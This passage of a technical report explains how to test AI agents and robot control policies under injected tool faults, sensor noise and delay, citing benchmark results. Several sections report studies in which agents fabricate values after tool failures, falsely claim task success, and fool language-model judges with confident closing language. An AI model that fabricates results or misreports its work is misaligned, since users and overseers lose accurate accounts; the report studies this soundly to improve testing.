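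The table shows seven of the ten models, ordered by a general capability index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Losses are relative to each model's ordinary score.

| Model | Capability index | APEX-Agents, ordinary | APEX-Agents, disturbed | Loss on APEX-Agents | Loss on Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 15.8% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% | 12.6% |
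| Kimi K3 | 60 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1% | 40.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4% | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% | 23.6% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 42 | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5% | 48.1% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest ordinary score of all ten models on APEX-Agents but lost almost half of it under the disturbances. A team choosing between the two DeepSeek models on ordinary tasks would have picked Flash, which was four points ahead of Pro without the disturbances but 33 points behind with them. On Toolathlon, the two DeepSeek models lost nearly the same share of their scores. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max had identical ordinary scores on APEX-Agents, but Qwen lost almost three times as much.

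On average, the three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others. Across all ten, however, the association between capability and robustness was weak and not statistically significant on either benchmark. The individual losses are imprecise because each model attempted each version of a task only once. A Toolathlon score of 16 means the model solved four of 25 tasks, so solving one more or one fewer would change the loss considerably.

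Success rates also don't show how much text a model processed to succeed. When Hunyuan-3-High succeeded under disturbance, it used 73% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) on average than when it succeeded on ordinary tasks. The median barely changed, because a few very long runs accounted for the increase. Under a tighter budget, some of those runs could have failed.

The failed runs suggest that error handling may never start because the agent doesn't notice a problem. Xu and colleagues examined 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had succeeded on the ordinary task and failed on the disturbed one. In 27, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. In 13, its first visible mistake was to accept a corrupted value and carry it forward. This fits the observation in *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) that local errors often spread through an agent's later decisions.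 The audit covered only failures of one model, so it can't show how often noticing a problem leads to recovery.

Weaker models can also be stable. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) simulates assistants that offer help unprompted, and raises the probability of tool failure in steps from 0.1 to 0.4. Claude still completed 40–45% of tasks at the highest setting. Llama's completion rate fell from 20% to 8%, while Qwen's stayed at 18–20% throughout, so Qwen was robust to tool failures even though it failed most tasks.

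Rankings on ordinary tasks can change without any injected fault. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that ten models ranked substantially differently on short tasks than on very long ones. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the harness, the software that supplies a model's prompts and tools. On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o fell from 61.2% to 28.7% and GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 20.0% to 55.7%, which reversed their order. Those models are old, but the result is a good reason to test a candidate in the harness it will use after admission.

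Rabanser and colleagues argue that two imperfect models with equal accuracy can still differ in whether they fail on a known set of tasks or unpredictably. This is their response to the argument that separate reliability tests will become unnecessary once models are capable enough. They accept that argument for a model that never fails, since it would be consistent by definition. But even a perfect score on canonical tasks wouldn't show a sandbox tester how a model performs under conditions that those tasks leave out.

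### Whether artificial disturbances are fair

A tester can also make a candidate look worse than it is by setting the fault rate too high, which creates failures that would rarely or never happen in use. With five calls per task and faults on 17.5% of calls, about 21% of runs contain two or more faults. If the real tool fails on 1% of calls, only about one run in a thousand does. A candidate that handles single faults well but not double ones would look fragile in the test but cause little trouble in use. Injecting exactly one fault per run avoids this, and the tester can study combinations separately.

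A disturbance can also make the task impossible, and then the test measures nothing. Xu and colleagues used a second language model to check that each disturbed task still had a solution. In one financial task, they removed a figure that the agent needed but let a simulated user supply it on request, so the agent could still reach the same correct answer.

The better defence against the objection is to draw disturbances from operating records that show which tools failed, how often, for how long and what they returned. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* did this by taking its mix of faults from reported incidents. The tester can still force each fault far more often than it occurs, to measure recovery in a reasonable number of runs. The recorded frequencies can then be used to estimate the effect in service.

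That calculation requires a separate result for each disturbance. Suppose a candidate recovers from 90% of timeouts and 30% of cases of outdated data. Its overall recovery rate would be 60% in a test with equal numbers of both, but 84% in actual use if the records contain nine timeouts for every case of outdated data. The separate rates remain usable if the mix changes, and developers can use them to see what to repair.

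Operating records only describe faults that occurred while the active version was running, so a candidate that calls a new tool, or calls an old one ten times as often, may encounter faults that nobody has logged. A short record may also omit a rare fault that could injure someone. Testers should still include such a fault, report it separately and mark its frequency as unknown.

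## Testing under noise and delay

An instruction to "add sensor noise" is too vague to make a test repeatable. Qin and colleagues disturbed object positions, observations, action timing and movement execution. They don't give the strength of any disturbance in their paper, and refer readers to the project's public code for the experiment configurations. Readers can't tell from the paper alone whether a candidate that passed had coped with a position error of a millimetre or of ten centimetres.

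### Specifying a disturbance

A repeatable disturbance needs an entry point, a distribution, a strength, a start, a duration and a seed. These are two invented specifications for the grasping skill:

| | Noisy box position | Late motor commands |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Between the camera software and the skill | Between the skill and the motor controller |
| Distribution | Gaussian with mean zero, a new error for every image | The same delay for every command |
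| Strength | Standard deviation of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 cm | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 seconds |
| Start | When the arm begins its approach | When the gripper is 5 cm from the box |
| Duration | Until the arm lifts the box | 2 seconds |
| Seed | One per task and repetition, shared by both versions | Needed only for the box's starting position |

The words "a new error for every image" matter because "Gaussian noise, 1 cm" could also describe a test that uses one error for the whole run. Suppose the skill averages ten images before it reaches for the box, and the error has a standard deviation of 1 cm. If each image has its own independent error, averaging reduces the standard deviation to about 0.32 cm. If the tester draws one error and keeps it for the whole run, as when somebody has knocked the camera out of place, averaging removes none of it.

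If the versions differ in speed, a delay that begins three seconds into the run might hit version 1.2 during its approach and version 1.3 after it has lifted the box. Starting the delay at an event, such as the gripper coming within 5 cm of the box, disturbs both versions at the same point in the task.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed specification for testing vision-language-action models under disturbance. It builds on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate or turning on a stove. It applies 22 disturbances, which affect the camera images, the instruction, the robot's readings of its own position, the commands to the arm, or the surroundings. Each disturbance has three numerical strengths. With 40 tasks and five seeds, that makes 13,200 disturbed runs per model, each paired with an undisturbed run that has the same task, seed and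 starting state. The disturbances never change the goal or the program that checks for success.

The researchers also published a cryptographic fingerprint of the file that lists all the runs. A reviewer can use the fingerprint to confirm that two versions were given the same test. It showed that some results for two of the seven models came from an older edition of the file. The researchers matched those results to the current list and kept them.

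One of their scales is poorly specified because it changes the kind of fault as well as its frequency. It removes the robot's readings of its own position with a probability of 10%, 50% or 100%. At 10%, the robot receives the previous reading instead, but at 50% and 100% it receives zeros. If success falls between the 10% and 50% levels, the tester can't tell whether the cause was the loss of more readings or the false readings of zero for the robot's joints.

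### Raising the strength in steps

Suppose the gripper can grasp the box if its position is off by no more than 1 cm, and the position error is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If only sideways errors matter, the probability of success is

P(success) = 2Φ(1/σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is in centimetres. If errors in two directions matter equally and are independent, and the gripper must end up within a circle of radius 1 cm, the probability is 1 − exp(−1/(2σ²)).

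| σ | Success, one direction | Success, two directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 cm | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 cm | 95.4% | 86.5% |
| 1 cm | 68.3% | 39.3% |
| 2 cm | 38.3% | 11.8% |

Testing at a single noise level reveals little, because a test at 0.25 cm would find nothing wrong and almost any version would look bad at 2 cm. It is more useful to find the level at which the success rate drops below what the job requires. If the job requires 90% and only sideways errors matter, that limit is about 0.6 cm. A tester can find it by starting with widely spaced levels and then adding more between the last pass and the first failure. The limit is most useful when compared with the real camera's measured error. If that error were 0.2 cm in service, the margin would be threefold.

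Real policies often degrade less smoothly than this formula suggests. The table gives success rates in percent at the mild, medium and strong levels for three of the models Chen and colleagues tested. Each figure is based on 200 runs.

| Disturbance and its three levels | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT | TBD-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0 | 92.5 | 95.5 |
| Image noise (σ = 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 on a normalized scale) | 74.0 / 71.5 / 70.0 | 64.5 / 57.5 / 56.0 | 65.5 / 66.5 / 66.0 |
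| Noise in the reported gripper position (σ = 1, 3, 5 cm, plus rotation) | 68.5 / 48.0 / 31.0 | 52.0 / 24.0 / 11.5 | 65.0 / 39.5 / 32.5 |
| Motion blur (5, 9, 15 pixels) | 65.0 / 34.5 / 0.5 | 56.0 / 26.5 / 2.0 | 65.5 / 66.5 / 64.5 |
| Blocked view (10%, 20%, 40% of the image) | 62.0 / 45.0 / 21.5 | 41.5 / 17.5 / 7.5 | 52.0 / 42.0 / 19.0 |
| Distracting instructions (1, 2, 3 clauses) | 69.0 / 68.5 / 71.0 | 0.5 / 0.5 / 0.0 | 67.0 / 64.0 / 60.5 |
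| Late commands (1, 3, 5 steps) | 72.5 / 63.5 / 35.0 | 59.0 / 44.0 / 14.5 | 65.0 / 55.0 / 42.5 |
| Dropped commands (5%, 10%, 20%) | 73.5 / 76.5 / 72.5 | 64.5 / 70.0 / 64.0 | 70.0 / 69.0 / 66.0 |

With five pixels of motion blur, π0.5 and TBD-VLA are practically tied. At 15 pixels, TBD-VLA still completes nearly two thirds of its runs, while π0.5 completes almost none. Testing only at five pixels would not have revealed this difference.

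The drop between the undisturbed runs and the mildest level is harder to interpret. π0.5's success rate falls from 97% to between 60.5% and 76% at the mildest level of every disturbance, including JPEG compression at quality 90, which a person would hardly notice. Adding one irrelevant object to the scene lowers it to 75.5%, but adding five lowers it only to 93%. The paper doesn't explain either result. Something other than the named disturbances, perhaps a difference in how the software ran the disturbed episodes, may have lowered every model's success rate. It is therefore safer to compare the levels with each other than with the undisturbed score.

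The software that adds noise and delay can itself affect a candidate's score. To check for this, a tester can run the candidate with the software switched on and the disturbance strength set to zero. If the score differs from the one obtained without the software by more than chance would explain, the software needs repair before anyone judges the candidate.

### Noisy sensors, corrupted observations and distracting text

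Sensor noise adds random errors to an otherwise sound measurement. Corruption removes or distorts part of the observation, as when a hand blocks the camera or a picture freezes. A system can often average out random errors, but averaging cannot recover a part of the scene that the camera never captured.

The effect of sensor errors depended heavily on which measurement was wrong. π0.5's score fell by 4 points between the mildest and strongest image noise, but by 37.5 points between the mildest and strongest noise in the reported gripper position. This is probably because errors in single pixels partly cancel across an image, whereas an error in the gripper's position directly shifts the model's estimate of where the arm is.

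Blocking the view was on average the most damaging of the 22 disturbances, cutting success to about a third of the undisturbed rate across all seven models and three levels. Other kinds of corruption affected some models but barely affected others. As JPEG quality fell from 90 to 20, UniVLA's success rate dropped from 50.5% to 5%, while TBD-VLA's stayed at about 65%. An operator who lowers video quality to save bandwidth could disable one robot with little effect on another.

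*LIBERO-Plus*, another extension of the same tasks, has a wider range of scenes. According to *DIVA* (2026), which used it to test a new method, it contains 10,030 task variants, of which 1,601 have sensor noise. The others change the camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording, the lighting, the background or the layout of the objects. In *LIBERO-Plus*'s original results (2025), OpenVLA-OFT completed 75.8% of the variants with sensor noise, 56.4% of those with a changed camera viewpoint and 31.9% of those with a different starting pose. Sensor noise did far more harm on long tasks with several steps, where success was 63.5%, than on tasks about where objects stand in relation to each other, where it was 96.3%.

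Newer methods have improved on these figures unevenly. With a different starting pose, the method in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reached 66.0%, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2%. With a different viewpoint, they reached 69.7% and 60.9% respectively. ΔWAM had the best overall success rate in its comparison, at 87.8%, but trailed the best competitor by 14.9 points on viewpoint changes, so the overall figure would be of little use to a team whose cameras sometimes get bumped.

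A policy might also perform well under image noise because it replays a memorized movement and makes little use of the image. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that reported accuracies above 90% largely reflect rote memorization of fixed mappings from the training set. The tester can check for memorization by moving the box as well as adding noise, so that the memorized movement no longer succeeds.

Systems that take instructions in words need separate tests for rewording and distraction. OpenVLA-OFT completed 56.5% of runs at the strongest level of paraphrasing, but only 0.5% when one irrelevant clause was added to the original instruction. AVA-VLA failed in the same way, while the other five models handled the added clause. *ReliabilityBench* mixes paraphrases with irrelevant details at its higher level, so its drop in success cannot be traced to either.

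Software agents encounter distracting text in tool output as well as in requests. A tester might leave the request unchanged and add an old, cancelled booking to the reservation history that the agent reads. The correct answer stays the same, so any change in success comes from the extra text.

Removing information is a different kind of disturbance. One LIBERO-MOR test deletes descriptive words and locations from the instruction but counts only the original goal as success. For example, "Pick up the black bowl next to the cookie box" may become "Pick up the black bowl", and with two black bowls on the table, the robot can only guess which one is meant. An agent that can ask questions should ask for the missing detail, and the scoring rule should accept that response.

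### Delay in a feedback loop

A robot can act late because its observations arrive late, it computes actions slowly, or its commands reach the motors late. If a box moves along a conveyor at 20 cm per second and the image is 0.1 seconds old, the box is already 2 cm from where the image shows it, and this error alone exceeds a tolerance of 1 cm.

Even with a stationary box, delay can make the arm unstable. Let x be the gripper's distance from its target and suppose the controller corrects this error at a rate proportional to its size. With a total delay of d seconds, the correction depends on the error as it was d seconds ago:

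dx/dt = −K x(t − d)

The gain K sets how strongly the arm corrects. Without delay, the error shrinks as e^(−Kt), so a higher gain always reduces it faster. Delay makes the arm keep correcting an error it has already removed, so it overshoots.

The limit follows from trying a solution of the form x = e^(st), which gives s = −K e^(−sd). At the boundary between shrinking and growing oscillations, s is purely imaginary, so s = iω. The real part of the equation then requires cos(ωd) = 0, which first happens at ωd = π/2, and the imaginary part requires ω = K. The loop is therefore stable only if

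Kd < π/2 ≈ 1.57

A gain of 5 per second tolerates a delay of about 0.31 seconds. A gain of 8 tolerates about 0.20 seconds.

Now suppose version 1.2 has a gain of 5 and the candidate, version 1.3, has a gain of 8. On a canonical task without delay, version 1.2 takes 0.46 seconds to reduce a 10 cm error to 1 cm, and version 1.3 takes 0.29 seconds. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, version 1.2 overshoots, but its swings halve about every 1.1 seconds. Version 1.3's swings double about every second until the arm reaches its speed limit or hits something.

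A learned policy has no single gain, and real arms are not linear, so the formula gives only a rough idea of where to place the test levels. In this example, they should be closely spaced between 0.15 and 0.35 seconds.

This equation adds observation delay and command delay together as d, but the two need separate tests. If each image is timestamped, the skill can estimate where the box is now, but it may be unable to compensate for a delay in commands reaching the motors. That delay also affects the command to stop, so an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels another 12.5 cm during a delay of 0.25 seconds, unless the emergency stop has its own connection.

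All seven models that Chen and colleagues tested succeeded less often as the delay grew. With commands five steps late, they retained between 15.7% and 44.5% of their undisturbed success rate. π0.5 illustrates a probable cause. It executes ten actions before it processes a new image, so with a five-step delay that image shows the arm only halfway through those actions, and the model plans from a position that the arm is about to leave.

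The ranking of the models also depended on the length of the delay. π0.5 was ahead of TBD-VLA at one and three steps but behind it at five, although the 7.5-point gap at five steps could be due to chance. Dropped commands did less harm than late ones in every model. After a dropped command, the arm stays where it is for one step, and later commands can make up for it. But the severity of the two disturbances isn't directly comparable, since there is no basis for treating a five-step delay as equivalent to losing a fifth of the commands.

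Delays measured in steps need to be converted to seconds before they can be applied to another robot. Five steps take 0.25 seconds at 20 commands per second, but a full second at five commands per second.

A simulator can hide the delay that the candidate causes. In PyBullet's deterministic stepping mode, which Qin and colleagues used, the simulated world advances only when the program issues a step command. A candidate could take two seconds to choose an action while the box on the conveyor stands still. If version 1.3 is slower because it uses a larger model, the extra time will not hurt its results in the sandbox. The tester should measure each version's computing time on the hardware it will run on and inject that time as a delay, before adding the same extra delay to both versions. Qin and colleagues expect that some candidates will pass every check in simulation but behave differently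 on real motors because of latency.

### Late replies to software agents

Delay can cause a language-model agent to act on outdated information. Suppose an airline agent reads that one seat is left, waits 40 seconds for a payment service, and then books the seat. Somebody else may have taken it during the wait. A test that only slows down the payment service would miss this problem, because the number of seats in the sandbox never changes. The tester also has to change the seat count during the wait and check whether the agent reads it again before confirming the booking.

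Retries can also duplicate actions. If the agent requests a refund and receives no reply within ten seconds, it may send the request again. If the refund system had already carried out the first request and was only slow to reply, the customer may get the money twice. Developers can prevent this by giving each request a unique label, so that the refund system recognises a repeat and doesn't issue a second refund. To test that protection, the sandbox must perform the action immediately and delay only the reply. If it also delays the action, or cancels it when the time runs out, a second refund may never occur, even without the protection.

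An agent can also mistake a late reply for the answer to a newer request. Suppose it asks for the fare to Paris, gives up waiting, and asks for the fare to Rome. If the Paris fare then arrives, the agent might quote it for Rome. The trace needs to record which request each reply belongs to, so that a reviewer can see why the agent misquoted the price.

The delays should depend on the agent's time limit. For a limit of ten seconds, delays of 5, 9, 11 and 30 seconds would cover replies that arrive well before, just before, just after and long after the limit. Random delays are a poor substitute because they may rarely exceed the limit. If response times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of two seconds, for example, only about one call in 150 takes longer than ten seconds.

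A time limit that is too short can also cause problems. Suppose a developer cuts it from ten seconds to three in a candidate version, so that the agent gives up sooner on dead connections. This makes no difference on canonical tasks, where the tools respond in half a second. With the slower response times above, the active version would repeat 0.7% of its calls and the candidate 22%. Repeating a booking or refund call could carry it out twice, and the extra calls may slow the tool down further.

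### Combined disturbances

In service, disturbances often occur together. An overloaded network both delays commands and drops images. Poor light makes a camera image noisier, and also more blurred because the camera needs a longer exposure.

The effects of two disturbances may not be additive. Suppose the gripper with a tolerance of 1 cm in one direction is subject to independent camera and arm errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. Either error alone causes 4.6% of grasps to fail, but the two together cause 15.7% to fail, compared with about 9% if the failure rates added. The rate is higher because the standard deviations of independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 0.71 cm.

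The combined loss can also be smaller than the sum. If a blocked view and motion blur both defeat the same difficult tasks, adding blur to a blocked view changes little. A test for interaction therefore needs four conditions: no disturbance, each disturbance alone, and both together. If S₀, S_A, S_B and S_AB are the success rates in those conditions, the extra loss from the combination is

extra loss = S_A + S_B − S₀ − S_AB

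In the gripper example, it is 6.6 percentage points. Each disturbance should be mild enough that most runs still succeed when it is applied alone. OpenVLA-OFT completes only 2% of runs under strong motion blur, so a second disturbance can lower its success rate by at most 2 percentage points.

Testing every combination is rarely practical. The 22 disturbances in LIBERO-MOR form 231 pairs, and with three levels per disturbance and 200 runs per setting, testing the pairs alone would take 415,800 runs per model. Chen and colleagues tested single disturbances and left combinations to future work. A tester who can't run every pair can start with those that share a cause, such as an overloaded network.

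Qin and colleagues combined sensor noise, shifted object positions and actuator delay to test whether the system could return to the previous version. It succeeded in about 47 of 60 attempts, the same as under sensor noise alone, yet they describe the combination as the most challenging condition. They don't report how strong the disturbances were, so readers can't tell whether combining them really added no difficulty or whether they were too mild to show an effect.

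Some repairs that make a candidate more tolerant of one disturbance make it less tolerant of another. Suppose a developer makes version 1.2 steadier under noise by averaging the last ten position readings, taken 20 times a second. Those readings are on average 0.225 seconds old, so the averaging acts much like a delay. With a gain of 5, the loop could tolerate 0.31 seconds of delay before the change. Now it can tolerate only about 0.15 seconds on top of the averaging, even allowing for the weaker corrections that averaging produces. A developer who fixes a candidate after a failed noise test should therefore repeat the delay test.

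## Testing with unavailable tools and faulty tool output

A slow tool still returns the right answer eventually, but other tools refuse the request, disappear, or return something wrong. An agent gets an error message if a file won't open, but if the file opens with half its rows missing, the agent may add up the remaining rows and give the user a wrong total. A wrong result presented as correct is called a silent failure, and the user has no reason to question it.

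### The main faults and the right response to each

The right response to a tool fault depends mostly on whether the fault persists. Retrying may get past a transient fault, but if the fault is persistent, the agent has to find another way to do the task or report that it couldn't finish.

| Fault | Example | Usual persistence | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | No reply within ten seconds | Transient | Retry once or twice, then use another route or report the failure. Before repeating a payment or booking, check whether it already went through |
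| Network error | The server returns error 503 | Transient | Retry once or twice, then use another route or report the failure |
| Rate limit | The tool refuses further requests for 30 seconds | Transient, but only after the wait | Wait as long as the tool requires, then retry |
| Denied permission | The agent may not read the file | Persistent | Don't retry. Use another source that the agent is allowed to read, or report the failure |
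| Missing resource | No file has that name | Persistent | Search for the right name, and never invent the contents |
| Changed format | A parameter has a new name | Persistent | Read the error and the tool's description, then correct the call |
| Truncated data | 20 of 40 rows arrive, with no error | Either | Retry once, then get the rest elsewhere or report that the data are incomplete |
| Wrong data | The tool returns last year's price | Either | Check another source, or tell the user about the doubt |

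Much of this advice matches a recovery guide that Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave to a model supervising other agents in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. Their guide doesn't cover rate limits, which caused the largest loss of any injected fault in *ReliabilityBench*, though that loss was only 2.5%.

A fault's name doesn't settle its persistence. Error 503 clears quickly if a server is restarting and never clears if somebody has shut the server down for good. The tester has to decide which case to simulate, because the two cases test different skills. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, show how much this matters. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks, and its faults either return an error message or return plausible but wrong output. Each kind comes in a transient and a persistent version. These are the average recovery rates of nine models whose prompt warned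 them that tools might fail:

| | Clears on retry | Doesn't clear on retry |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Plausible but wrong output | 27.7% | 17.6% |

A test with only transient errors would produce a figure near 81% and show little more than that the agents retry. A persistent error is harder because the agent has to switch to another tool, or stop if the task has no other solution. The 27.7% is perhaps the most informative figure, because one more call would have returned the right data, but an agent that sees nothing wrong has no reason to make it.

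### Injecting a fault step by step

Suppose an agent must report last quarter's revenue. It normally queries a database with 40 orders, and an export file contains the same orders. A tester could inject a fault as follows:

1. Choose the target call. Here it is the database query, which the tester identifies by the tool's name and some of the text in its arguments. The fault applies to the first call that matches.
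2. Cause the fault. An interceptor between the agent and the database can replace the reply, or the tester can make the real database fail, for instance by locking it.
3. Fix what happens on a retry. A transient fault might occur exactly twice and then clear. With a persistent fault, every repeat returns the same error or the same 20 rows.
4. Provide another route where the task should have one. The export file serves this purpose. A second version of the task, without the file, tests whether the agent reports the failure honestly.
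5. Confirm that the fault took effect. The tester logs both the real reply and the altered one, and checks that the agent made the call and that the alteration changes the answer.

Testers can simulate a failure by intercepting a tool call or by breaking the real component, depending on whether the agent should still be able to reach the same resource another way. Kaynar and colleagues removed all access rights from a file before the run, so the agent could not open it with any tool. If they had intercepted only the file-reading tool, the agent could have read the file with a shell command. That would be acceptable in a test of one broken tool, but it would invalidate a test of denied permission.

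Their transient faults cleared with a probability of 50% on each retry, so an agent that retries three times would still have no data in one run out of eight by chance. Fixing the number of failures in advance makes the comparison between a candidate and the active version fairer.

An alternative route also needs its own test, which can be a scripted solution run with the fault switched on to confirm that the route leads to the right answer. Kaynar and colleagues write that every task had an alternative route, but only 6.6% of runs with denied permission ended correctly, and they call such denials nearly unrecoverable. The published results don't show whether the agents overlooked routes that worked or some of the routes didn't work.

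### Confirming that the fault took effect

The easiest mistake to overlook is attaching a fault to a call the agent never makes. This happened in 118 of the 2,100 faulted runs by Kaynar and colleagues. Truncation also fired in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, for example because the reply had only one row.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, used a reference solution to each task to choose which tools to remove and which parameters to rename. The missing-tool faults still fired in only 71% of trials, and the renamed-parameter faults in 74%, because agents found other ways to work. ToolMaze avoids much of this problem by attaching the fault to a group of interchangeable tools. The first tool the agent calls gets the fault, and the others keep working.

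Researchers disagree about whether to count runs in which the injected fault never took effect. Kaynar and colleagues kept them, which makes the faults look milder than they were. Kraishan excluded them, leaving 1,694 of 1,920 trials, but these are the trials in which the agent's own choices led it to the fault. If a candidate avoids a fragile tool more often than the active version does, excluding the runs without a fault hides a real advantage. For each version, a tester can report the results with and without these runs, and the share of runs in which the fault took effect.

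Kraishan also tested the injector before collecting any data. On every task, an automatic check confirmed that undisturbed runs contained no injected fault, that each fault fired exactly once and no earlier than planned, and that the same inputs produced the same fault. For corrupted values, it also checked that the value's type and the environment's state did not change. Such a check takes little work, and a reviewer can reasonably ask for it.

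### How four agents responded to nine faults

Kaynar and colleagues gave each agent 30 tasks that required two to seven tool calls. The eight tools could read, write, list and find files, run shell commands, query databases, request web pages and do arithmetic. Most components were real, including the file system and the databases, and a local web server returned prepared data. Each agent attempted every task three times under each fault that could apply to it.

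Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the known correct one. An answer counted as fabricated if it asserted a wrong or unsupported value. A run counted as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data were unavailable, stated no result or produced no answer, so in some of these runs the agent may just have run out of steps.

| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
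|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |
| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

DeepSeek and Claude Haiku scored less than five points apart on correct answers, but Haiku fabricated more than three times as often. A tester who recorded only correct answers would have rated them nearly equal.

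The type of fault made an even larger difference:

| Fault | Persistence in the test | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated data | Persistent | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | Persistent | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Denied permission | Persistent | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Transient | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Transient | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
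| Login required | Persistent | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Program exits with an error | Persistent | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Missing resource | Persistent | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Locked database | Transient | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

The figure for truncated data is probably too low as a measure of the danger, because the truncation altered the data in only 223 of the 324 runs. About 124 runs ended in fabrication, and if all of them were among those 223, the rate would be about 56%.

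The other fabrication rates may overstate the effect of the faults, because any wrong answer stated as fact counts as fabricated, including mistakes the agent would have made anyway. Each agent also did 90 runs without faults, but the paper doesn't report their results, so readers can't subtract those mistakes.

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the fault than on the model. In their analysis, the fault type explained 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model explained 3.8%. The larger share for fault type supports their conclusion, but about 90% of the variation came from something else, such as the task or chance. Results from one set of tasks may therefore not carry over to another.

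They had first tried to sort runs by behaviour, with labels such as "retry loop" or "goal drift". Two language-model judges gave the same label to only 67% of a sample of 216 runs. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.58 for the behaviour labels. When the same judges compared each answer with the correct one, they agreed on 94% of runs and kappa rose to 0.91. A tester should therefore prepare the correct answer to every task before the first run.

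*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports that customer-service agents often claimed success after failing, even with no injected faults. In existing records, 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs ended with such a claim. Five language models were used as judges to distinguish these false claims from true ones. Their AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false claim as more suspicious than a random true one, never exceeded 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the agent had finished the task.

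### How agents come to accept bad data

In an example from Kaynar and colleagues, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up correctly and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The agent had accepted the data on first contact without checking whether any were missing, which the researchers call silent ingestion. The paper classifies this as fabrication, although the agent didn't invent anything.

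To test this explanation, the researchers changed only the tool's reply and kept the task, target call and persistence of the fault the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when the tool denied the request. DeepSeek's rate was 25% with partial data and zero with a denial. Llama-3.1-8B's was 37% with partial data and 33% with a denial, so the weakest model often gave a wrong answer even when the reply made clear that it had no data.

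Fabrication was also more common among agents that rarely retried. On persistent faults, the rate was 20.7% after at most one retry of a failed call, 11.9% after two and 7.0% after three or more. These figures don't establish that retrying prevents fabrication, because the retry count covers only calls that visibly failed. Truncated data, the most misleading fault, never causes a visible failure, so those cases fall in the low-retry group. When the tool denied access, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

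For truncated and malformed data, the researchers therefore counted repeats of the faulty call itself. Agents repeated it at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. The other 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating the call helps, and in this test a repeated call would have returned the same bad data.

Kraishan measured more directly whether agents notice a fault. Six models worked on 24 tasks in simulated settings such as a file system, a travel agency and a stock-trading service. The injected fault either returned an error or altered the content of a valid reply, for example by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked, so some of the 58.8% may not have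 been reactions to the fault.

A check of the final state would have missed most of this difference. After a corrupted value, 60.4% of trials ended in the same state as an undisturbed run of the same task, while two undisturbed runs matched each other only 63.3% of the time. When the agent only reads a wrong value and repeats it to the user, the database doesn't change, so the tester has to check the answer as well as the state.

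Truncating tool output can have opposite effects. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked for a single value, such as an account balance, and cut the tool's reply off before that value appeared. They counted an answer as dishonest if it gave an unsupported value or a false excuse for not giving one. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered dishonestly in only 3.5% of these cases, because the gap was obvious. The rate was 45.3% when the tool reported success but returned a marker such as "[REDACTED]" in place of the value. In Kaynar and colleagues' test, by contrast, the truncated table still contained enough rows to produce a total. A specification should therefore state what remains after truncation as well as how much the tester removes.

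### Visible errors and pressure to answer

Sethi and colleagues found no dishonest answers when the tool reported an error, which seems to conflict with the fabrication rates of 6% to 15% that Kaynar and colleagues found for visible errors. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Sethi and colleagues asked for one value from one tool, so the agent could only report the failure or make up a value. In Kaynar and colleagues' longer tasks, an agent could work around the error and then make a mistake with other data.

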